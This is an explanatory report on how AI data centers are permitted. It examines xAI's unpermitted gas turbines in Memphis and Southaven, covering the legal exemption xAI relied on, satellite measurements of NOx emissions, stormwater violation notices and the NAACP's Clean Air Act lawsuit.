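# Permit violations in AI data center construction and what they show about developers' response to oversight

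## What permits does an AI data center need, and why would a company build without them?

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models need very large ones, and electricity has become the main limit on how fast they can build. Data centers of all kinds now use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects that they will use 9 to 17 percent by 2030, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

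Some companies building for AI have installed gas-fired power plants, or started construction, before obtaining environmental permits that regulators, courts or opponents say they needed. The best-known case concerns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has belonged since early 2026 to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It ran gas turbines without air permits in Memphis, Tennessee, and again across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Such cases matter to neighbors because of the exhaust and noise, and to people who work on AI policy because a company's conduct toward an air regulator might be a sign of how it would treat an AI regulator. How reliable a sign it is depends on details such as which permit applied, who had to hold it, and whether anyone with authority has decided that the company broke the law.

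In this report, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable ones of their day. It may own its data center, rent it, or rent it out to others. An operator owns or runs a data center or its power plant and would normally hold the permits. A tenant pays for computing capacity in a data center that someone else runs. One company can fill several of these roles. In Southaven, xAI is a developer and, through a subsidiary, an operator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a tenant in the data centers that xAI built there.

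### The approvals, from land to power

A data center in the US needs approvals from more than one office. The table lists the main approvals roughly in the order a project reaches them, although companies pursue several at once and often request a grid connection first because it takes the longest.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county council, or its planning board | Whether the land may hold this use; distance from homes, height, noise |
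| Building permit | City or county building department | Structural, electrical and fire safety |
| Stormwater permit | State environmental agency, in most states | Mud and pollutants that rain washes off the construction site |
| Wetlands permit | US Army Corps of Engineers, with a state certification | Filling of streams and wetlands, and what the builder will do to make up for it |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Emissions from turbines, engines and backup generators |
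| Water supply | Local water utility; in some states also a state agency, for wells | Whether the source can meet the demand for cooling water |
| Grid connection | Electric utility, often with the regional grid operator | Whether lines and power stations can carry the new load, and who pays for upgrades |

The rules for several of the permits listed above are changing. On 2 December 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) announced a final rule on the state certification that goes with a wetlands permit. A federal agency may not license a discharge into protected waters until the state certifies the project or waives its right to do so. According to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026), the new rule allows states to consider only water quality and bars them from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests,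 which could restart the one-year review period.

A data center that draws all its power from the grid, with some diesel generators for emergencies, can often meet the air permit requirements in the table without much trouble, but one with its own gas plant usually has difficulty.

### How the air permit works

Under the federal Clean Air Act, EPA sets national standards for how much of certain pollutants outdoor air may contain, and each state writes a state implementation plan, its set of rules for meeting those standards. Once EPA approves the plan, its rules also bind companies under federal law, and federal courts can enforce them. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. In states without an approved permitting program, EPA may delegate permitting to the state or issue the permits itself, according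 to its *Learn About New Source Review*.

New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, governs new sources of pollution. Its main requirement is a preconstruction permit, which a large source must have before building starts.

The first step is to calculate a site's potential emissions, which generally means what its equipment would emit running at full capacity all year. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* defines a source as major if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it belongs to a listed category such as large steam-electric plants. In areas that already fail a national air standard, the threshold is 100 tons, and sometimes lower. For gas turbines, the pollutant that matters most is nitrogen oxides (NOx), combustion gases that irritate the lungs and form smog.

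The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI in April, estimates that 27 turbines at the Southaven site could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. That alleged total averages about 63 tons per turbine, although the turbines have quite different pollution controls. At that average, it would take four turbines to reach the 250-ton threshold. Whether the site crosses it therefore depends on whether the law counts the turbines separately or as one power plant.

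An operator can lawfully stay below the threshold by accepting a permit with an enforceable cap, for instance on running hours. The agency then counts only the capped emissions. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* calls such a plant a "synthetic minor source". For emergency generators, EPA's guidance suggests assuming 500 hours of operation a year instead of the full 8,760. A plant below the threshold may still need a state permit, because states run their own programs for smaller sources, with differing exemptions.

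A major source in an area that meets the national air standards then goes through the review set out in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. The applicant analyzes the existing air around the site, normally with a year of monitoring data, and must show that the plant will not push pollution above the national standards or use more than its allowed share of the remaining clean air. For each pollutant, the agency sets the best available control technology (BACT), which is an emission limit rather than a specific technology. The limit reflects the greatest reduction the agency decides, case by case, that the plant can achieve after taking energy, environmental and economic impacts into account. For a gas turbine, meeting the limit may in practice require selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most of the NOx from the exhaust. Areas that fail a standard apply a stricter test, the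 lowest achievable emission rate. The public can then comment at a hearing on the plant's effect on air quality, the proposed controls and alternatives to building it. The agency must grant or deny the permit within one year of receiving a complete application.

That deadline excludes the time a company spends gathering data and completing the application. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026), says the whole process often takes a year or more.

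EPA has explained several times since 1978 why permitting must come before construction instead of relying on an inspection of the finished plant, and *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a rule proposed in May, collects those explanations. In an early memo, EPA warned that a regulator would find it very hard to refuse a permit if doing so meant leaving a finished structure idle. In 1996 the agency said that letting companies invest first, by placing "equity in the ground," would weaken both the regulator's discretion and the public's ability to challenge the permit. The same reasoning applies to AI data centers, because it is much harder to refuse a permit for a turbine that already powers a working facility than for one that hasn't been built.

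Under the current rules, a company may plan, order equipment, clear and grade the land, and store machines on site while it waits for a permit. It may not lay foundations or underground pipes for equipment that will pollute. The May proposal would let builders put in concrete pads, utility lines and some buildings before the permit arrives. EPA still listed it as a proposal on 1 October 2026. Even if EPA adopts it, companies would still need the permit before installing the turbines.

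The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit for any plant that burns fuel in units with a combined heat input capacity of 50 megawatts or more, regardless of how many tons of pollution they emit. The permit's limits are based on the "best available techniques" that EU reference documents describe for each industry. The directive forbids operating without the permit but leaves early construction to national planning law, so it has no exact counterpart to the American concern that money already spent on construction ("equity in the ground") will influence the permit decision.

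### Who can enforce the rules

The state agency that issues the permits is also the first to enforce them. In Mississippi that is the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), the state's air and water regulator. Under *42 U.S.C. § 7413*, when EPA finds that someone has violated a state plan or a permit, it must notify both the violator and the state, and after 30 days it may order compliance. According to its website, EPA will generally act when a state fails to, but it has discretion. When Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the Southaven site for *"A different set of rules"*, EPA would not discuss its enforcement options there. A spokesperson replied that approving turbines was a matter for state or local authorities.

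Congress also lets any person sue an alleged violator in federal court, under the citizen-suit section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*. For most violations, the plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice to EPA, the state and the violator, and cannot sue if EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing its own case in court. The notice rule does not apply to a claim that someone is building a major source without a preconstruction permit. A judge can order the violator to comply and can impose civil penalties. The penalties go to the US Treasury, not the plaintiff, though the court may award legal costs.

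A citizen suit matters most when a state agency and a company agree that the company needs no permit. The agency then has little reason to sue, and private plaintiffs may be the only ones who bring the question before a judge.

### Why companies make their own power

On-site generation means producing electricity at or near a data center, usually from gas, instead of drawing it from the public grid. It has spread because getting a grid connection takes longer than building a data center. The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates 36 to 84 months for the connection and 12 to 24 months for construction. By those estimates, a company that starts both on the same day would wait one to six years for grid power after the building is finished.

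Heavy-duty turbines for a conventional gas plant now take three to seven years to arrive, according to Rabobank, so companies have turned to equipment they can get sooner. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* reports generators strapped to semitrucks and turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships. Another option is the temporary turbine, a gas turbine that is mounted on a trailer, can arrive in weeks, and is said to be at a site for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's account, which draws on emails between xAI's consultant and MDEQ, an xAI subsidiary bought the Southaven land in July 2025, had three turbines there on 1 August, and eighteen by the end of October.

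It is uncertain how far the practice will spread, since most of the figures are for planned projects. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running in March 2026 and about 114 gigawatts planned, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The February 2026 edition of *Bypassing the Grid*, by the energy-data firm Cleanview, identified 46 US data centers planning their own power, totaling 56 gigawatts. In a later edition, the firm's chief executive, Michael Thomas, counted 59, with about 90 gigawatts. Many announced projects will probably never be built. Still, developers are clearly moving toward on-site power, and each gas plant that goes ahead will need an air permit or a justification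 for operating without one.

Companies buy turbines because the grid is slow to supply power, but they may run them without a permit because waiting for one would delay opening. A developer that spends two years building a data center could apply for the air permit at the start and have a fair chance of holding it when the servers arrive. xAI moved faster by looking for a vacant factory in Memphis, to avoid building from scratch, and then bringing in turbines on trailers. On that schedule, a year of permit review may be the longest wait left, and each month of it costs the company revenue.

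Mounting turbines on trailers makes them quick to install, and it also gave xAI a legal argument for skipping the air permit review. Mississippi's regulator took the view that portable units could run for up to a year without a permit, though the NAACP and others dispute that reading. A company in xAI's position may sincerely believe that it is following the law, or it may have chosen the equipment because of the argument. The choice of equipment alone doesn't show which.

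### Four kinds of case

"Built without a permit" can thus describe anything from plain lawbreaking to careful compliance, and the difference matters a good deal when the conduct is used as evidence about a company. The cases fall into four categories.

A *violation found by a court* is one where a judge has ruled that the operator broke the law. Early rulings, such as one allowing a lawsuit to go ahead, do not count because the judge has not yet decided what happened or what the law required.

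A *violation found by a regulator* is a formal conclusion, in a notice, order or penalty, by an agency with authority over the site that the operator broke a particular rule. The operator may still contest the finding in court. A general statement of policy does not count. For example, EPA wrote in January 2026 that turbines of this kind can need permits, which weakens the case for an exemption, but it made no finding there about Southaven. An agreed order, which is a settlement between a regulator and a company that sets terms and deadlines, counts only if it contains a finding, and companies often settle without admitting anything.

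A *disputed violation* is one that someone alleges, the company or its regulator denies, and no court or competent agency has yet decided. Southaven was an example in early 2026. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, reviewed Floodlight's thermal images of the running turbines and said they showed "a violation of the law". MDEQ told the same reporters that the units were exempt under state rules. Buckheit's experience gives his opinion weight, but he no longer speaks for any regulator.

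The last category is *lawful use of an exemption*, where a rule removes the duty to hold a permit. Examples include a plant that accepts a cap on its emissions to avoid major-source review and a builder who grades a site while the application is pending. William Jerome, an alderman in Southaven, would also put xAI's temporary turbines here. He told Scientific American, "are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they’re not illegal." The state regulator held the same view, but the NAACP had asked a federal court to decide the question. A case belongs in this category only if a court has upheld the exemption or nobody is contesting it.

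## What did xAI build and run in Memphis and Southaven?

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and put it into an AI division called SpaceXAI. Court papers still name X.AI Corp. and MZX Tech LLC, the subsidiary that owns the Southaven power plant. Here "xAI" refers to the business under all of these names.

xAI's data centers in the area are close together. Colossus 1 is in South Memphis. Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, just north of the state line, and gets power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI is building a third data center, Macrohardrr, in Southaven.

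### Colossus 1: an application for 15 turbines, and 35 on site

Work on Colossus 1 began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which tracks the site through satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. By early September its computing equipment could draw about 139 megawatts, and by February 2025 about 278. The grid could not supply that much, so the site relied on gas turbines until a new substation was built. In May 2025 the substation was supplying 150 megawatts, according to *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, a statement from the Greater Memphis Chamber, the business group that often spoke for xAI in the city.

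In August 2024, the nonprofit law firm Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC, 2024) wrote to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, that xAI was operating turbines without them. SELC knew little about the turbines. Its public records requests had produced nothing relevant, and it got the make of the smaller ones from a news article that relied on an X user's reading of satellite images.

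In January 2025 an xAI affiliate applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), the letter that preceded the Southaven lawsuit, describes it as an application for a synthetic minor permit, which keeps a site's emissions below the major-source thresholds. A site becomes a major source of hazardous air pollutants if it emits 10 tons a year of any one of them. The affiliate calculated that the 15 turbines would emit 9.5 tons of formaldehyde a year, and at that rate a sixteenth would have put the site over the threshold.

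The site had 35 turbines. SELC learned this from aerial photographs it took with SouthWings, a group that arranges flights for environmental organizations. An NAACP statement dates the photographs to March 2025, while SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* lists them under 9 April. Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 were running. SELC then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images, which it released on 24 April, showed more than 30 turbines giving off heat. A thermal image shows only the turbines that are hot when it is taken, and more than 30 is hard to reconcile with the mayor's figure of 15.

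xAI itself said little. ProPublica reports that residents had one chance to hear from the company in person, at a county hearing that April, where an executive named Brent Mayo read a statement. The clearest account of its position came from Shannon Lynn, a consultant who handled its air permits. As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, Lynn told a webinar that the 35 turbines needed no permits because temporary sources may stay in place for up to 364 days. So xAI's side didn't dispute the number of turbines, at least by June 2025. It disputed the need for permits. Willison (2025) also noted that the turbines lacked SCR, which would have cut the NOx in their exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2, and that xAI planned to start using it only once it had its permits.

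In May 2025 the chamber promised that xAI would remove the temporary turbines over two months, except for about half of those in operation, which would stay until a second substation opened in the fall. In June the NAACP reported that newer satellite images showed some smaller units gone and three larger ones added. The county granted the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July, and SELC complained in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that others were still in use. According to the NAACP's later letter, the site ran on permitted turbines and grid power by the end of that summer.

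SELC credits the removal to the NAACP's first threat to sue, in June. The threat may have sped up the removal, but the chamber had announced the plan a month earlier, and a grid connection gave xAI a separate reason to stop burning gas. Since about June 2026, xAI has rented all of Colossus 1's computing capacity to Anthropic.

### Southaven: from 3 turbines to 69

xAI had bought the building for Colossus 2 in March 2025, while the argument over Colossus 1 was under way. In July its senior manager for infrastructure told a Memphis newspaper that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at the first site. On 25 July Mayo emailed MDEQ to say that xAI would bring in temporary turbines "to be used prior to receiving the air permit" for a permanent plant on the same land. The email gave no number of turbines, no models and no emissions. MDEQ replied four days later that its exemption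 for portable units applied, and the first three arrived on 1 August.

MDEQ then asked for details, which xAI's consultants supplied by email. The emails, which SELC later obtained through records requests, show the plan growing from 16 turbines in August to 17 and then 18 in September, and 27 in December. Photographs from a SouthWings flight on 31 October confirmed 18 turbines on the site, and a thermal image from the same flight showed at least nine running.

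The NAACP says in its complaint that, besides the trailers, xAI installed concrete pads under the turbines, at least ten transformers, gas and water lines, and two buildings that the NAACP believes are switch houses. It also says the exhaust stacks on the units with SCR are at least as tall as a three-story building. These descriptions come from a plaintiff, though photographs accompany them, and the NAACP uses them to argue that xAI intended the installation to last.

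In January 2026 xAI said publicly that it was running 27 turbines for Colossus 2, according to Scientific American. That was probably the number installed, because the consultants had told MDEQ in December that 18 were operational and that the other nine would not run until they had their pollution controls. In late January Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and saw 15 turbines running. State records it obtained showed 18 in use since at least November. xAI did not respond to Floodlight's questions. In February the NAACP complained that neither xAI nor MDEQ had made any public announcement about the plant, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's January statement unless the NAACP meant a notice to residents.

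xAI had applied for the permanent plant's permit in July 2025, just before the first temporary turbines arrived. Mississippi's permit board approved it unanimously on 10 March 2026, as Stribling reported in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*, and issued it the next day. It allows xAI to build 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, all of them with SCR. In its application xAI estimated that they could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and over 1,300 tons of pollutants harmful to health. SELC appealed, and the board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

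The permit covers those 41 turbines but none of the temporary ones. Supply problems delayed the permanent turbines, and at least 27 of them were still under construction in July. In the meantime, xAI brought in more trailer-mounted turbines.

The best record of that expansion is the inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which MZX Tech and the state signed at the end of July. It lists an arrival date for each temporary turbine, so readers can check the figures used earlier in the year.

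| Date | Turbines on site, by the order's inventory | Figure that others had at the time | Latest public figure from xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | 18, from aerial photographs | None |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 27, from aerial photographs | 27 |
| 6 May 2026 | 54 | 33 in the NAACP's court filing; 46 from MDEQ | 27 |
| 15 May 2026 | 58 | 57, from the consultants' list | 27 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60 | 60, from MDEQ | 27 |
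| 30 July 2026 | 69 | 69, from the order | 69, in the order it signed |

Outsiders counted the turbines correctly through the winter but fell behind in the spring. On 6 May the NAACP asked the court to halt 33 turbines, as Earthjustice announced in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. (Earthjustice and SELC, both nonprofit law firms, represent the NAACP.) According to the order's inventory, the site had reached 33 turbines on 25 March and passed that number two days later.

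MDEQ then told Mississippi Today that the number of turbines was 46. The agency said that xAI had reported the additions only that week and was not required to report them, according to Rozier in *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. The new turbines added more than 500 megawatts, according to Taft (2026) in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*.

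Even the count of 46 was too low, since the inventory dates 54 turbines to 6 May or earlier. Nine days later, the consultants sent MDEQ a list of 57. The NAACP's lawyers told the court that the previous list had been "outdated the moment it was sent," Memphis Flyer reported, and the inventory supports their claim.

MDEQ's turbine counts came from lists that xAI's consultants sent, so they were not independent. xAI answered its regulator, and much of what is known about the plant comes from those answers. But in the spring of 2026 it reported turbines after they had arrived, and it had not updated its last public figure of 27 by the time the plant had more than twice that many. The exemption, as MDEQ applied it, did not require xAI to report sooner or keep the public figure current. If the plant had needed a preconstruction permit, xAI would have had to disclose the turbines and their emissions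 before installing any of them.

The 69 turbines had a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, roughly 50% more than the permanent plant will have. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The rest inject purified water, which is less effective at controlling nitrogen oxides (NOx). Under the order's schedule, 11 turbines were due to shut down in August 2026, and 42 may stay into 2027.

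### Measuring the exhaust from space

The number of turbines doesn't show how much they pollute. The temporary units have no air permit, so no permit conditions require monitors in their stacks, and the July order calls for emissions tests only on the 14 units with SCR. Neighbors have tried to measure the pollution themselves. One resident, Taylor Logsdon, put up three air monitors, which recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months. The monitors could not detect whether the particles came from the plant.

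Researchers at MIT and Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that measures emissions from the air and from space, looked for the plant's NOx by satellite in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon et al., 2026). They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour. It measures the amount of nitrogen dioxide, one of the two gases that make up NOx, in the column of air above each patch of ground. Each patch is about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so a single image is often too coarse to distinguish one plant.

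They first compared concentrations before and after the plant opened. From April to July 2025, before it opened, the highest concentrations in the area were over Memphis, to the northeast. In the same months of 2026, the peak was 66 percent higher and directly north of the plant, the average downwind direction. The average concentration within 10 kilometers had risen by half. An older gas plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority stands nearby, but its stack monitors recorded only about 20 kilograms of NOx an hour in both periods. The wind, which disperses pollution, had weakened by about 15 percent, too little to explain the change.

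To estimate how much the plant emits, Gauld and colleagues combined the hourly images for each two-week period from August 2025 to August 2026. They threw out images with clouds or little wind, then rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Combining the aligned images averages out random noise and reveals a plume too faint to see in a single image. They also subtracted the city's usual pollution, which they estimated from images taken before the turbines arrived.

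Next the researchers drew lines across the plume at different distances from the plant. For each line, they added up the nitrogen dioxide along it and multiplied by the wind speed to get the mass crossing it each hour. They then multiplied by 1.38 to account for nitric oxide, the other gas in NOx. Lines close to the plant give too low a figure because much of the nitric oxide has not yet turned into nitrogen dioxide. Distant lines also give too low a figure because some of the NOx has reacted into other compounds before reaching them. So the researchers averaged only the highest fifth of the estimates, which came from the middle of the plume. Moving that cutoff up or down by ten percentage points changed the result by less than 1 percent.

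Gauld and colleagues tested the method on seven US power plants with continuous monitors in their stacks, using data from December 2024 to June 2026. The satellite estimates correlated with the monitor readings (0.77) but were too low, by a factor of 1.78 on average and between 1.44 and 1.89 at individual plants. Other researchers using TEMPO had found a similar bias. The team therefore multiplied its Southaven estimates by 1.78. One weakness is that the seven plants are in remote places with clean air around them, while Southaven is on the edge of a city and needed a different way of removing the background.

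They first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of NOx an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 ± 165, and in August the rate peaked at about 1,250. They then added up the permit's hourly limits for the 41 permanent turbines, which range from 1.45 to 3.74 pounds per turbine across three models, and got a total of about 47 kilograms an hour. The measured average is about 19 times that, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 26. Without the correction factor, the average was 489 kilograms an hour, still about ten times the permitted total. Their analysis could not have detected a plant emitting only 47 kilograms an hour.

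The nineteenfold ratio measures roughly how much more NOx went into the air than the permanent plant may emit with its required controls. It does not show that xAI exceeded its permit nineteenfold, because the 47-kilogram limit covers the permanent turbines and the plume came from the temporary ones, which had no permit limit. If the law required a permit for the temporary turbines, running them was unlawful at any level of emissions. If it did not, they could emit more than 47 kilograms without breaching the permanent turbines' permit. Whether they needed a permit is before a federal judge, who refused on 30 October 2026 to dismiss the NAACP's suit, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

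The two fleets also differ in size. By July, the temporary turbines had about 50% more capacity than the permit allows. This difference explains some of the August peak but little of the average, because the study's figures imply an installed temporary capacity of about 1,160 megawatts over the months the average covers, close to the permitted 1,200.

Most of the gap must come from the missing SCR. xAI's consultants told MDEQ that the larger temporary turbines emit NOx at 25 parts per million, while the company's permit application gave 2 parts per million for a turbine with SCR. By those figures, a fleet with no SCR would emit about twelve times as much NOx as a fleet of the same size with it. Some of the temporary turbines did have SCR, which would lower the ratio. The satellite result is higher than twelve, though the low end of its range comes close. Either the turbines are dirtier than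 the consultants said or the satellite method overestimates emissions somewhat at this site. Stack tests on the other 55 turbines would show which, but the order doesn't require them.

### Water: a paused plant and two notices of violation

xAI also promised to build a facility in Memphis to recycle water. City officials never obtained a binding agreement, and construction stopped with the project partly finished. Sarah Houston, who directs the local group Protect Our Aquifer, told the city council that completing it would cost another $100 million. Doug McGowen, the head of the city's utility, said that he had learned of the pause "at the same time as everyone else." He added that xAI had restructured and brought in an entirely new engineering team, and that SpaceXAI's president had told him work could resume in early 2027. Pressed by the council, the city attorney acknowledged that Memphis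 was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership."

The pause did not violate any permit, and a company is free to drop a project it never contracted to finish. The episode is still informative because xAI had made a public commitment that no regulator could enforce.

The stormwater case in Southaven differs because a regulator has formally accused xAI of breaking a rule. Earlier in 2026, MZX Tech asked MDEQ for stormwater permits to start construction on land in Southaven, including the site of Macrohardrr, a $20 billion project. At a meeting in July, it "became apparent" to MDEQ that construction had already started, affecting about 30 acres. Mississippi Today reported these details in an article that Broadband Breakfast republished as *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

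Inspectors visited the next day, 16 July. At Macrohardrr they found no controls around the storm drains. Work there seemed to have begun around the start of the year, and the property's last construction stormwater permit had expired in 2023. At a second property, a former training facility beside Horn Lake Creek, they also found the drains unprotected. On 10 August MDEQ sent MZX Tech two notices of violation, warning of penalties of up to $25,000 for each day work continued without the permits.

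The public learned of this from a filing SpaceX made with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 22 October. SpaceX said the fines could reach $6.1 million and that it was cooperating and discussing a single agreed order to cover both matters. MDEQ released details two weeks later but would not confirm the amount. At $25,000 a day, $6.1 million equals 244 days of violation, or about four months at each of two sites, but xAI has not explained how it calculated the figure.

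MDEQ's notices count as a regulator's finding, and as of early November the two sides had not announced a settlement. On the facts reported so far, xAI has a weaker defense on stormwater than on the turbines. MDEQ had told xAI in writing that the turbines were exempt, but it says the company needed stormwater permits, and it had received xAI's applications for them. The requirement was also not new to the company. MDEQ's *MZX Tech LLC*, the state's file on the Stanton Road power plant, shows that MZX Tech obtained construction stormwater coverage for that site in October 2025, a few months before work apparently began at Macrohardrr.

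On 26 October 2026, four days after the investor filing, MZX Tech applied for construction stormwater coverage for Project Mitchell in Southaven, according to an MDEQ log that does not give the location. At about the same time, Musk announced two more data centers for the city (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

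## Did xAI's turbines need permits?

xAI does not claim to have held an air permit for the temporary turbines in Southaven. It claims that it didn't need one. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown, of the federal district court in northern Mississippi, rejected the company's main argument, which was that turbines on trailers are "mobile sources." She has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law. The company had also installed its first turbines there fifteen months before she wrote, so a fair judgment of its conduct depends on how clear the law was in the meantime.

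### The exemption xAI relied on

Brent Mayo told MDEQ in an email on 25 July 2025 that, in xAI's view, the law "allowed" it to install and run the turbines without permits. MDEQ agreed four days later in a two-paragraph letter quoted in the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The agency called each turbine "mobile" because it would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because xAI intended to keep it at the site for less than twelve months. Mississippi's governor later described this as a determination that such turbines are mobile sources outside the Clean Air Act's permitting requirements, according to a letter quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

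Mississippi's air rules list fifteen kinds of equipment that need no permit to build or operate. The list includes mobile sources but not temporary equipment. The twelve-month limit resembles one in EPA's definition of a "nonroad engine," a category that includes portable generators on construction sites. A portable engine can count as a nonroad engine, and therefore as a mobile source, but not if it stays in one place for more than twelve months.

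xAI already knew this line of argument from Memphis, where its consultant had cited a limit of 364 days. The timeline in *Primary documents*, an unofficial online archive of the dispute, also shows that Shelby County published a "Nonroad Engine Decision" on 2 July 2025, together with the Colossus 1 permit.

In June 2026 xAI asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. Its lawyers argued that the turbines were mobile and exempt, and that MDEQ had signed off on them under the state's air rules (Hardiman, *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines*). The order of events helps the company, because it brought in turbines only after writing to the agency that administers the rules and getting a written answer.

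The answer carries less weight than it appears to, though, because Mayo's email gave MDEQ too little detail to determine whether the plant would be a major source.

The agency also applied the twelve-month limit to each turbine instead of to the plant, which would let a site run on temporary turbines for years by replacing each one within twelve months. The NAACP's lawyers call this "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan." EPA's definition of a nonroad engine prevents this by adding a replacement engine's time at the site to that of the engine it replaced.

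### The NAACP's case

The NAACP argues that the Southaven plant is one stationary source and that no exemption covers it. The first of the three claims in its complaint does not depend on the plant's size, because Mississippi requires a permit before anyone builds any new stationary source. The state defines the term as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits a regulated pollutant.

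The second claim is that the plant needed the preconstruction permit for major sources, with an emission limit based on BACT. An engineer working for the NAACP calculated that the 33 turbines the NAACP had counted by April 2026 could emit about 2,508 tons of NOx a year, ten times the 250-ton threshold. The six newest account for about 775 of those tons, an average of about 129 each, so two of them would be enough to cross the threshold.

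xAI could avoid that result only if the law counted each turbine separately. The company's own permits make this hard to argue. In Memphis, its affiliate added up the emissions of 15 turbines to show that the site stayed below a threshold. In Southaven, MDEQ permitted the 41 permanent turbines as one plant with a single NOx limit of about 423 tons a year.

Some of the temporary turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which the best available control technology (BACT) standard would probably require. The NAACP argues in its complaint that voluntary controls are no substitute for a legal duty to run them continuously. Without a permit, xAI could switch off the equipment and not breach any emission limit set for the site.

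The third claim concerns hazardous pollutants. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, almost twice the threshold at which federal rules require a plant to limit, test and monitor its emissions.

All three claims fail if the turbines are mobile sources, and much of the dispute has been over what that term means. Mississippi's rules don't define it, so the NAACP relies on EPA's regulations, which define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines don't propel themselves or carry anything, so they aren't vehicles of either kind. They could still be nonroad engines, but the Clean Air Act excludes from that category any engine subject to the federal performance standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards cover gas turbines that burn fuel above a fairly low rate, 10 million British thermal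 units an hour, and the NAACP says every turbine at the plant exceeds it.

If this reasoning holds, neither the trailer nor the twelve months matters. The brief also gives physical details that make the word "mobile" sound strained, such as the weight of one common model (more than 200,000 pounds), but the argument doesn't depend on them.

The NAACP's best evidence that "temporary" plants need permits is another passage in Mississippi's rules. It allows the state's Permit Board to issue a statewide permit, or one covering several areas, to a facility that will stay at each site only for a while. There would be little reason to offer such a permit if temporary plants needed none. xAI could answer that the passage is meant for stationary plants that are moved between sites, but this helps only if its turbines are mobile sources.

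The NAACP argues that MDEQ's letter does not protect the company if the agency was wrong, because a state agency cannot waive federally enforceable rules by letter. It cites a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed a citizen suit even though the state had decided that no permit was necessary, and an Indiana federal court decision that reached a similar conclusion about enforcement by the US government. Neither decision binds a court in Mississippi.

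The brief also cites rulings that the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, which means a company can violate it while honestly believing that it complies. On that view, xAI could have broken the law whatever it believed, although its beliefs still affect how much its conduct reveals about the company.

### What EPA wrote in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 EPA published new performance standards for stationary combustion turbines. These limit emissions from new turbines, whether or not the site also needs a preconstruction permit. Two passages, both quoted in the NAACP's brief, bear on xAI's argument. EPA described a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself and is not meant to move while working, and added that it "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability." EPA also wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, "even those that may be portable," as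 stationary sources rather than nonroad engines.

Neither passage changed policy. The previous standards, which the NAACP quotes in its complaint, already contained the sentence about mounting a turbine on a vehicle, and EPA's older rule on hazardous pollutants from turbines defines "stationary" in much the same way. Before January, a company's lawyers had to connect several definitions to see that a turbine on a trailer was probably a stationary source, which they could afterward read in one sentence. A company building a 495-megawatt power plant can afford lawyers to work through those definitions, although MDEQ's letter gave xAI a reason not to check carefully.

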